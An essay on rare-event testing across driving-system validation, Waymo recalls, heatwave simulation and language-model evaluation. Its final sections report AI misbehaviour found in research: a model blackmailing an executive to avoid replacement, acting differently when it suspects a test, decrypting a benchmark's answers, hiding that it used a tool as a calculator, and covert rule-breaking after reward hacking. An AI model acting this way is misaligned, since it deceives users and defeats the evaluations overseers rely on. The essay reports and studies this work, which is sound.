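Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a 10% relative standard error takes about 100 million tests. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes testing at this scale, with about 800 million random simulations of a simple intersection that ran for three weeks and produced about 5,000 failures.

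*Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing tests from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts by its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), where p is the natural distribution and q the proposal:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[test i fails]

Suppose failures naturally happen once in a million tests, and a proposal distribution makes them happen once in 100 while keeping the natural proportions between different kinds of failure. Every failure is then 10,000 times as common, so each has a weight of 0.0001. After N tests, the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of √(0.99 / (0.01 · N)), which falls to 10% at 9,900 tests. Those tests would typically contain 99 failures, and 99 × 0.0001 / 9,900 gives the natural rate of one in a million.

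An even better proposal would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal P, the probability of failure, so a single test would give its exact value. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P. Practical methods try to approximate it.

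*Flow to Rare Events* (2024) describes the estimate as unbiased whichever proposal the tester chooses, with only the number of tests needed changing. This requires the support condition. Even then, the estimate is right only on average over repeated experiments, so a tester who runs the experiment once can get a result that is too high or too low.

Suppose half of the one-in-a-million failures come from vehicles cutting in and half from floods. The tester designs a proposal that makes cut-ins cause a failure in one test in 100. Flood failures become rarer than in real driving, at one in 100 million tests. Each cut-in failure then has a weight of 0.00005, and each flood failure has a weight of 50.

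There is a 99.99% chance that 9,900 tests produce no flood failure. The tester then reports a failure rate of about one in two million, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 10%. The other one time in 10,000, a single flood failure adds 50/9,900 to the estimate and makes it about 5,000 times too high. The estimate is correct only when averaged over both cases, weighted by their probabilities.

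| Proposal | Weight of a failure | Tests for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 1 | 100 million |
| All failures equally boosted, to 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 9,900 |
| Cut-ins boosted, floods suppressed | 0.00005 or 50 | 2.5 billion |
| Half natural tests, half from the row above | 0.0001 or about 2 | 98 million |

The last row shows a common safeguard: drawing half of the tests from the natural distribution, so that no weight can exceed 2. This removes nearly all the savings in this example, but the result is no worse than random testing.

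### Rare-event simulation for driving

O'Kelly and colleagues applied these methods to a complete driving system, including software that steers from camera images. They simulated a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California with six vehicles, and learned the natural behaviour of the other five from recorded traffic. They counted a scene as dangerous if the car came within a fraction of a second of a collision. To find a proposal, they ran a batch of simulations, selected the most dangerous 1%, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those cases, and repeated the process. Under the resulting proposal, the other vehicles boxed the car in, and the traffic behind it drove 20% faster.

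Sampling from the learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous scenes as random simulation. For an event with a probability of about one in 100,000, 100,000 weighted simulations gave an estimate of 20 ± 9 per million, compared with 20 ± 14 from 100,000 random ones. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 simulations (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the proposal. For one more frequent event, the weighted estimate was 1.08 ± 0.10 per thousand, while 1.3 million random simulations gave 1.33 ± 0.03. The gap could be chance, or the proposal may miss some of the dangerous scenes.

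Weights are hard to control in complex traffic because a test lasts many time steps, and its weight is the product of one ratio per step for each vehicle whose behaviour the tester altered. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) keeps the weights manageable by letting all the surrounding traffic drive naturally except at critical moments, when the software makes one vehicle more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. Every unaltered step has a ratio of exactly 1, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

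A neural network learned how much to raise that probability. Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, who described the curse of rarity, co-wrote the paper and used the remedy from their theorem. In a preliminary task, training only on critical moments meant dropping 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

In the basic highway test, the crash rate rose from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per 400-metre drive in natural traffic to 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times as high. The weighted estimates agreed with those from natural traffic within the precision of the tests, including for each type of crash. The number of tests needed for a fixed precision fell from 190 million to an average of 91,000. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the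 other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

In one experiment, Feng and colleagues got a poor proposal when they trained the network on tests that its own current proposal had generated. The finished proposal underestimated the true crash rate, even though a steep rise in the crash rate during training had looked like progress. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed proposal that kept exploring.

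Their tests varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles. They suggest the method could include weather, given enough data on how often each condition occurs. A flood test would therefore need a realistic flood rate to give a realistic crash rate.

Later work covers more realistic systems. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo (2024) report in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* that their adaptive method found ten times as many problems in real driving data as random or importance sampling. The variance of its rate estimates was 15 times smaller than with random sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned methods to a commercial self-driving truck system for the first time and found failures where random testing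 had found none.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, want independent testers to use the approach before companies deploy autonomous cars widely. A traffic model that copies ordinary driving well can still produce the wrong number of crashes, because its data contain so few. For their proposed test, they therefore give simulated drivers human errors, such as failing to notice one of the nearest vehicles, and adjust the frequency of each error until the mix of crash types matches real accident statistics.

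Liu and colleagues add a second test in ordinary situations, modelled on a driving licence exam. They cite research in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test of only rare scenes would miss such failures.

### 400 heatwave simulations in place of 50,000

Climate research provides the clearest demonstration that oversampling can preserve true frequencies. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (*Physical Review Letters*, August 2026), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues test their emulator-guided rare-event sampling method, AI+RES, on week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest. They use the climate model PlaSim, which needs little enough computation to run 50,000 times as a reference.

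AI+RES used 400 PlaSim runs, which worked as follows:

1. All the runs start from the same weather on 2 July, with tiny differences that grow over time.
2. On 22 July, 27 July and 1 August, the runs pause. From each one, the emulator makes 100 forecasts of the average temperature in the first week of August.
3. The algorithm copies runs with hot forecasts and ends runs with cool ones, keeping the total at 400. Specialists call this splitting and killing.
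4. Each copy gets a small disturbance so that it develops differently, and PlaSim continues.

The algorithm sets how many copies each run gets, so it can correct for the oversampling by weighting each run. If forecasts follow a bell curve, a run forecast to be two standard deviations hotter than average gets about seven copies at the first selection, and each copy counts as roughly 0.15 of a run. A run with an average forecast has a 28% chance of continuing, and counts as 3.6 runs if it does. The probability of a heatwave is the total weight of the runs that end in one, divided by the number of starting runs.

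| Method | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50,000 PlaSim runs | Taken as the truth |
| AI+RES | 400 PlaSim runs | Close to the reference up to events with a probability of 1 in 50,000 |
| Ordinary runs | 400 PlaSim runs | Accurate only up to about 1 in 50 |
| Rare-event sampling guided by current temperature | 400 PlaSim runs | Levels off beyond about 1 in 100 |
| Extreme value theory | 400 PlaSim runs | Range includes the truth, but is up to four times as wide as for AI+RES |
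| Emulator alone | 50,000 emulator runs | Wrong even for events with a probability of about 1 in 10 |

The fourth row is another case of a poor proposal. The temperature ten days before a heatwave does not predict it well, so the algorithm copied the wrong runs. Its results falsely suggested an upper limit on how hot a week could get.

On its own, the emulator got both the average temperature and its variability wrong. For France, it gave the right temperature for a roughly 1-in-2,000 event, but only because its curve happened to cross the true one there. It still worked well as a guide for choosing runs, since ranking runs takes less accuracy than estimating probabilities.

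With ordinary runs, the team would have needed more than 100 times as many to collect the same number of 1-in-10,000 heatwaves. In the Midwest, estimating the probability equally precisely would also have taken more than 100 times as many. In France, the figure for equal precision peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 times for the rarest events, probably in part because the emulator has no data on soil moisture. Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather* gives a figure of up to 1,000 times, well above these measurements.

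These figures leave out the time the emulator's forecasts take. The emulator in this test was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, so the 120,000 forecasts would take roughly ten times as long as the 400 PlaSim runs, and the speedup over the 50,000-run reference would fall to about twelvefold. With a detailed climate model, which can be 10,000 times slower than an emulator, the forecasts would add almost no computing time.

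The probabilities also describe only repeats of one summer starting from the same weather on 2 July, which is narrower than "once in 10,000 years" suggests. For France, the team chose a starting point that had led to the hottest early August in the emulator's 100 years of training data. The team describes how to remove the restriction to a single starting point but has not yet done so.

Copied runs also resemble each other. In *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, Finkel and O'Gorman (2025) describe this as a general problem for brief events, because the copies have little time to drift apart, and address it by choosing when to disturb the runs. In AI+RES, variety stayed fairly high for events as rare as 1 in 1,000, but fell quickly for rarer events in the Midwest. A hundred of the rarest Midwest heatwaves would be less useful as training data than a hundred independent examples.

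Weights can recover only how often events occur in the model that generates them, which may differ from how often they occur in reality. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* does not test how well PlaSim's heatwaves match real ones. Lancelin and colleagues plan to combine simulated extremes with historical observations.

*Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) depends even more on the model, because everything runs inside an AI emulator. It divides a hurricane's development into stages of falling pressure, then multiplies the rate at which promising storms start by the chance of passing each stage. From the weather of 9 September 2022, shortly before Hurricane Fiona formed, the emulator started 0.100 promising storms a day, and the chances of passing the four stages were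 0.726, 0.906, 0.910 and 0.276. The product is about 0.017 hurricanes a day.

Across 98 starting dates, these rates were on average 1.03 times those from counting hurricanes directly, and the method used 3 to 140 times less computing. Schreck and colleagues stress that this agreement shows that they calculated the rates correctly, not that the emulator forms hurricanes as often as the real atmosphere does. If the emulator forms them twice as often, both rates will be double the true rate.

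### Generators that give no probabilities

In these methods, generation determines which cases the developer sees, and weighting sets how much each one counts. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette proposed a similar division for training in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), with an outer loop that gathers or generates new data and an inner loop that chooses what to emphasise within it. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* proposes retraining the emulator on the extremes generated by AI+RES, then using it to guide the search for further extremes.

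Whether to apply weights that cancel the oversampling depends on the purpose. Testers need them to estimate the real crash rate from deliberately dangerous traffic. In training, they can undo the benefit of oversampling. In Waymo's experiment with clips ranked by difficulty, such weights raised collisions. The developer of a flood-warning system can train on the oversampled mix without weights, then adjust the predicted odds to match the true frequency of floods.

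These methods all require known probabilities. AI+RES sets the number of copies itself, and the driving tests record how likely each manoeuvre was in natural traffic and in the test. A developer who types "a flooded street in San Antonio" into a world model gets a scene without either probability, but can still weight floods as a group. In the first example, 80 of 1,080 records were generated deep floods, against a true rate of one in 100,000, so each would get a weight of about 0.00014. This gives deep floods the right total weight but does not correct the generator's mix of depths, speeds and times of day.

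Tian and colleagues estimated the missing ratio by training a classifier to tell real records from generated ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a record a 20% chance of being real, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. But this works only where real examples exist. If the data contain no real deep floods, an accurate classifier will label every deep flood as generated, and the resulting weight of zero will remove the cases the developer wanted to add.

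The developer then has to take the frequency from another source, such as river gauges or flood maps. Any error in that figure carries over to the corrected odds. If deep floods are ten times as common as estimated from the maps, those odds will be ten times too low.

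## Whether invented situations match the ones a system meets

Accurate images and correct weights help only with situations included in the training data. A generator produces what an engineer asks for, or what a search finds using a target the engineer sets, so its examples depend on someone's idea of what could go wrong. A log can include situations nobody anticipated, but only those that happened to the recording vehicles. The choice between them depends partly on whether the situations missing from the log matter more than those the engineer failed to imagine.

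### What logs miss and what engineers miss

More driving can fill some gaps in a log. For example, a fleet that has never encountered a horse on a motorway may encounter one in its next hundred million miles. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes a gap that more driving does not fill, because the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become dangerous. A thousand recordings of children stepping into the road may all end with the car safely stopped, in which case none of them shows what happens if the car brakes a second late.

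A generator trained on driving logs with few accidents inherits that gap, which is why such models predicted harmless endings moments before real collisions. In the world models that *AD-R1* (2025) describes, obstacles on an unsafe path vanished. *Breaking survivorship bias* improved generation by adding real accident videos to the training data. The researchers also collected real sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings to test how well the model's guidance worked outside simulation.

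Road tests can also miss rare dangers. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) describes how Baidu, which runs robotaxis in 28 cities, tests each new version of its driving model. The version drives more than 700,000 km with a human safety operator, and Baidu releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the 3/n rule, a clean run of that length rules out only rates above about one dangerous situation per 233,000 km. Baidu's cars have driven more than 240 million km with no operator, and a rate just under that limit would have produced about a thousand dangerous situations. Baidu cites the cost of these tests as an argument for its own world model.

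Engineers can overlook ordinary situations when they invent scenes. The generated scenes that Waymo published in February 2026 include a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, but no closed freeway lane. Companies pick striking scenes for a showcase, so the published scenes are weak evidence of what Waymo generates in private. However, the recalls that followed involved much more ordinary situations.

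### Floods, cones and school buses

After the May recall over the San Antonio flood, Waymo issued another in June, covering 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The filing gives two explanations, which may both apply: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. By 29 June Waymo had updated every car capable of driverless operation with software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one.

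Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a lasting fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

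Waymo also issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove off while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

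Waymo had shown a simulated flood two months before San Antonio, but there is no public record of what its cars trained on, so it is unclear whether simulation failed. The cars may never have trained on generated floods, or they may have trained on the wrong kind. The flooded cul-de-sac in the February scene looks very different from water across a 40 mph road. The cars may also have trained on suitable floods and failed anyway.

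According to the filings, the car in San Antonio detected the water, so at least part of the failure lay in what it did next. More pictures of floods would mainly train it to detect water, which it could already do. It lacked an example in which the right response was to stop rather than slow down.

Waymo's logs also contained construction zones, which are one of the eleven categories in the dataset that Xu and colleagues drew from those logs in 2025. The missing cases may have been combinations, such as a closed lane that appears just as the car is avoiding something else. Combinations are much rarer than their parts. With 20 kinds of hazard there are 190 possible pairs, and if each hazard appears independently in one scene in a thousand, any particular pair appears in one scene in a million. A log with many construction zones can therefore contain very few examples of the pair that matters,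 while a generator can produce any pair that an engineer thinks to request.

The eleven autumn incidents show that fixing the recorded failures did not remove the general problem. The June update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The recalled fleet was about 16% larger in November than in June, and the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update is not public.

### Turning one failure into many

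A popular proposal is to treat each field failure as a seed and have a generator grow many variants from it. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese opinion column whose title asks why world models for driving get stuck at roadworks, makes the case using Waymo's June recall. The column takes for granted that Waymo had floods and construction zones in its training system, without giving a source, and argues that nobody can list every road situation in advance. A company should therefore compete on how quickly it learns from the failures it has. For one wrong turn into a construction zone, the procedure would be:

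1. Rebuild the recorded scene as an interactive simulation.
2. Vary the speeds, the placement of the cones, the behaviour of nearby cars and the type of closure.
3. Train the driving software on some of the variants.
4. Test the new version on the variants, and check that it has not become over-cautious elsewhere.

Generating variations of a logged failure combines the strengths of the two sources, because the failure is real and the generator can produce many examples like it. The *Scenic* experiment did this on a small scale when it generated new training images from one misread picture of a car. According to University of Michigan (2026), combining simulated and real near misses with crash data can improve the safety of driving software by 90% in the best case.

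The fourth step matters because a fix for one situation can cause failures in another. The DoNews column reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan call this the seesaw effect. To address it, they select which failures the software should learn from, instead of adding as many as possible.

The proposal also has a weakness that the column doesn't discuss, which is that somebody still has to choose what to vary. An engineer building variants from the April events in Phoenix would probably have changed the position, lighting and wording of ramp closure signs. Varying the signs would not have produced the May failures, in which cars passed between cones.

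Waymo could use events it has already recorded to test whether training on variants of some events reduces failures in others. It could train one version of its software on variants of the April events and test it in reconstructions of the May ones, then train another on variants of both and test it on the autumn ones. A third version, trained only on real construction scenes retrieved from the logs, would show whether generating variants works better than selecting real data. If variants reduce failures only in the kind of event they came from, the method fixes known faults but does little to prevent new ones.

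This kind of comparison can be made openly for other companies' models. *OpenLongTail* (2026) uses simulated tests to compare driving models given extra training on real rare scenes with models given extra training on synthesised ones. Work zones are one of the four categories. Before the extra training, two versions of the driving model Alpamayo each collided in 50% of the work-zone tests, so Waymo's system is not the only one that has difficulty with closed lanes.

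### Written and resampled tests of language models

Developers looking for rare bad behaviour in a chatbot, such as deceiving a user, can likewise invent situations that might bring it out or look through real conversations.

Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, generates situations from short descriptions that researchers write, called seeds. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up any documents and tool results needed. The model under test responds over several turns, and a third model scores the transcript. Anthropic's first trial ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a description of a behaviour. It analyses what the behaviour would look like, then generates scenarios meant to provoke it, runs them and scores them. Its main result is an *elicitation rate*, the share of scenarios in which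 the behaviour clearly appeared.

An elicitation rate is useful for comparing two models on the same set of scenarios. It does not measure how often a model misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios come from the generator's distribution. Correcting for this would require an importance weight for each scenario, which depends on how probable that scenario is among real conversations, and nobody knows that probability. A model that misbehaves in 20% of Bloom's scenarios might do so in one real conversation in a thousand, or in none.

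Invented stories can also provoke reactions that have little to do with the harm involved. In Petri's first trial, models playing employees of fictional companies sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders even when the researchers had made the supposed wrongdoing harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic interpreted this as the models partly following the pattern of a whistleblower story.

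OpenAI described the other approach in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Take real past conversations and remove details that identify the user.
2. Delete the old model's last reply.
3. Have the new model write a reply at that point.
4. Have an automated grader check the reply for bad behaviour.

OpenAI used this method to study a fault in GPT-5.1 that it called "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving the user the impression that it had searched for something. The fault came from a flaw in training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. A scenario writer seems unlikely to have thought of it, but it turned up in ordinary requests.

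Resampling real conversations with a new model doesn't fully reproduce the situations that model will meet. The earlier turns contain the old model's replies, and the test ends before the user can react to the new model's reply. When the new model calls a tool, the tester usually has to simulate the result. A more capable model will also receive requests that nobody made of the old one. And a sample of conversations, like a driving log, can miss a rare behaviour by chance.

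### When a model recognises the test

A language model may notice that a scenario is invented and behave differently because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of human judges scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts in which an AI agent carried out tasks with tools than on plain chats.

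Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, unprompted, in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. This is probably an undercount, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and in some of these experiments the model misbehaved more.

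A model can behave very differently when it concludes that a situation is a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company where one way to avoid being replaced was to blackmail an executive. When told to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap.

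In January 2026 Anthropic updated Petri with a filter that checks whether the auditor's actions look realistic, and reported that models less often mentioned being tested. But a few weeks later it described two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a hard web-search question, suspected that the question came from a benchmark, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers.

Resampling largely avoids the problem because the user's words are real. OpenAI found that models mentioned being tested about as rarely in resampled conversations as in live ones, and more often in its conventional tests. Resampling has less of an advantage for agents that work for hours with files and websites, because a tester has to recreate much more of the surroundings.

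Beery and colleagues' classifier also represented simulated and real deer separately, but it had no incentive to treat them differently. A language model can infer what a test is for, so the same separation could let it learn to behave differently in invented scenarios than in real ones.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Even a perfectly realistic test is small compared with real use. A developer might test a thousand requests before releasing a model that will answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to forecast rare behaviors in large-scale use.

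They start from the fact that a model's replies vary, so any request has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in testing. They call this the request's *elicitation probability*, p. For a specific reply, they can calculate it from the model's own word probabilities. For a broader behaviour, they sample many replies to the same request and count. They then convert each probability into a score:

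ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that for the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of requests scoring above ψ, and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

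In this invented example, a developer tests 1,000 requests and, for simplicity, fits the line through only two of them. The worst request, which represents one in a thousand, has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, for a score of −1.93. The tenth worst, which represents one in a hundred, has a probability of 0.001%, for a score of −2.44. The score therefore rises by about 0.51 for each tenfold increase in rarity.

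| Number of requests | Score of the worst request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | 22% |

If the developer had made each of the 1,000 requests once, the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared. But the forecast is that a million requests will include one that produces it about a fifth of the time.

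Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested. Most forecasts of the probability that the worst request would produce the behaviour fell within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is precise enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to confirm that a risk is below a set limit.

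Forecasting a rare behaviour from a line fitted to test results assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests the model receives later. Suppose one request in 10,000 is in a language in which the model's safety training works badly, and half of these produce the behaviour. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The fitted line will then describe only the other requests, but a million real requests will include about 100 in that language, and about 50 of those will produce the behaviour. If the line is fitted to invented requests, the forecast also assumes that users write like the generator.

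Unlike importance sampling, the forecast doesn't require the probability of each case, because it uses samples drawn directly from the target distribution. But it covers only the kinds of request in the sample.

### Training on written emergencies

Testers can tolerate some difference between invented and real scenarios if they only want to find faults, but when a system trains on invented scenarios, what it learns must also apply to real ones.

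In an early attempt, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, a US safety organisation, tried to build a filter that would stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. They hired contractors to write passages that fooled the filter, some using a tool that suggested changes, and retrained the filter on those passages. Contractors then needed 44 minutes instead of 20 to find a new failure by hand, and 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool. The filter did no worse on ordinary text. But a person could still find a failure in under an hour, which is far short of the reliability the project aimed for.

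In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of principles against covert rule-breaking, then tested them on 26 kinds of scenario that differed from the training ones. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is a large effect, and the tests were not copies of the training scenarios. But they were still invented, and the trained models more often reasoned that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this belief itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use, and the 0.4% can't be read as a rate for real users.

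OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) offers evidence from real conversations. The company had trained the model on tasks it could not complete, some with broken or missing tools, and rewarded it for admitting failure. On conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, the company flagged 2.1% of the reasoning model's replies as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference came from the invented tasks.

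Good behavior learned in one kind of situation does not always carry over to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then begun to misbehave more widely. After ordinary safety training with chat-style requests, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped reduce this misbehavior.

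Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the blackmail scenario. Training on situations close to the test suppressed the behaviour in that test but carried over poorly to others. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice carried over better, although these conversations looked much less like the test. Examples that explained the reasons for a choice also worked better than examples that only showed the right action.

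In written scenarios, resemblance to the feared event may therefore matter less than variety and sound reasons. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from other written tests. Deceptive replies are common enough in real traffic to count before and after training, but blackmail is too rare for that, so we have no comparable measurement of whether training against it works outside a test.
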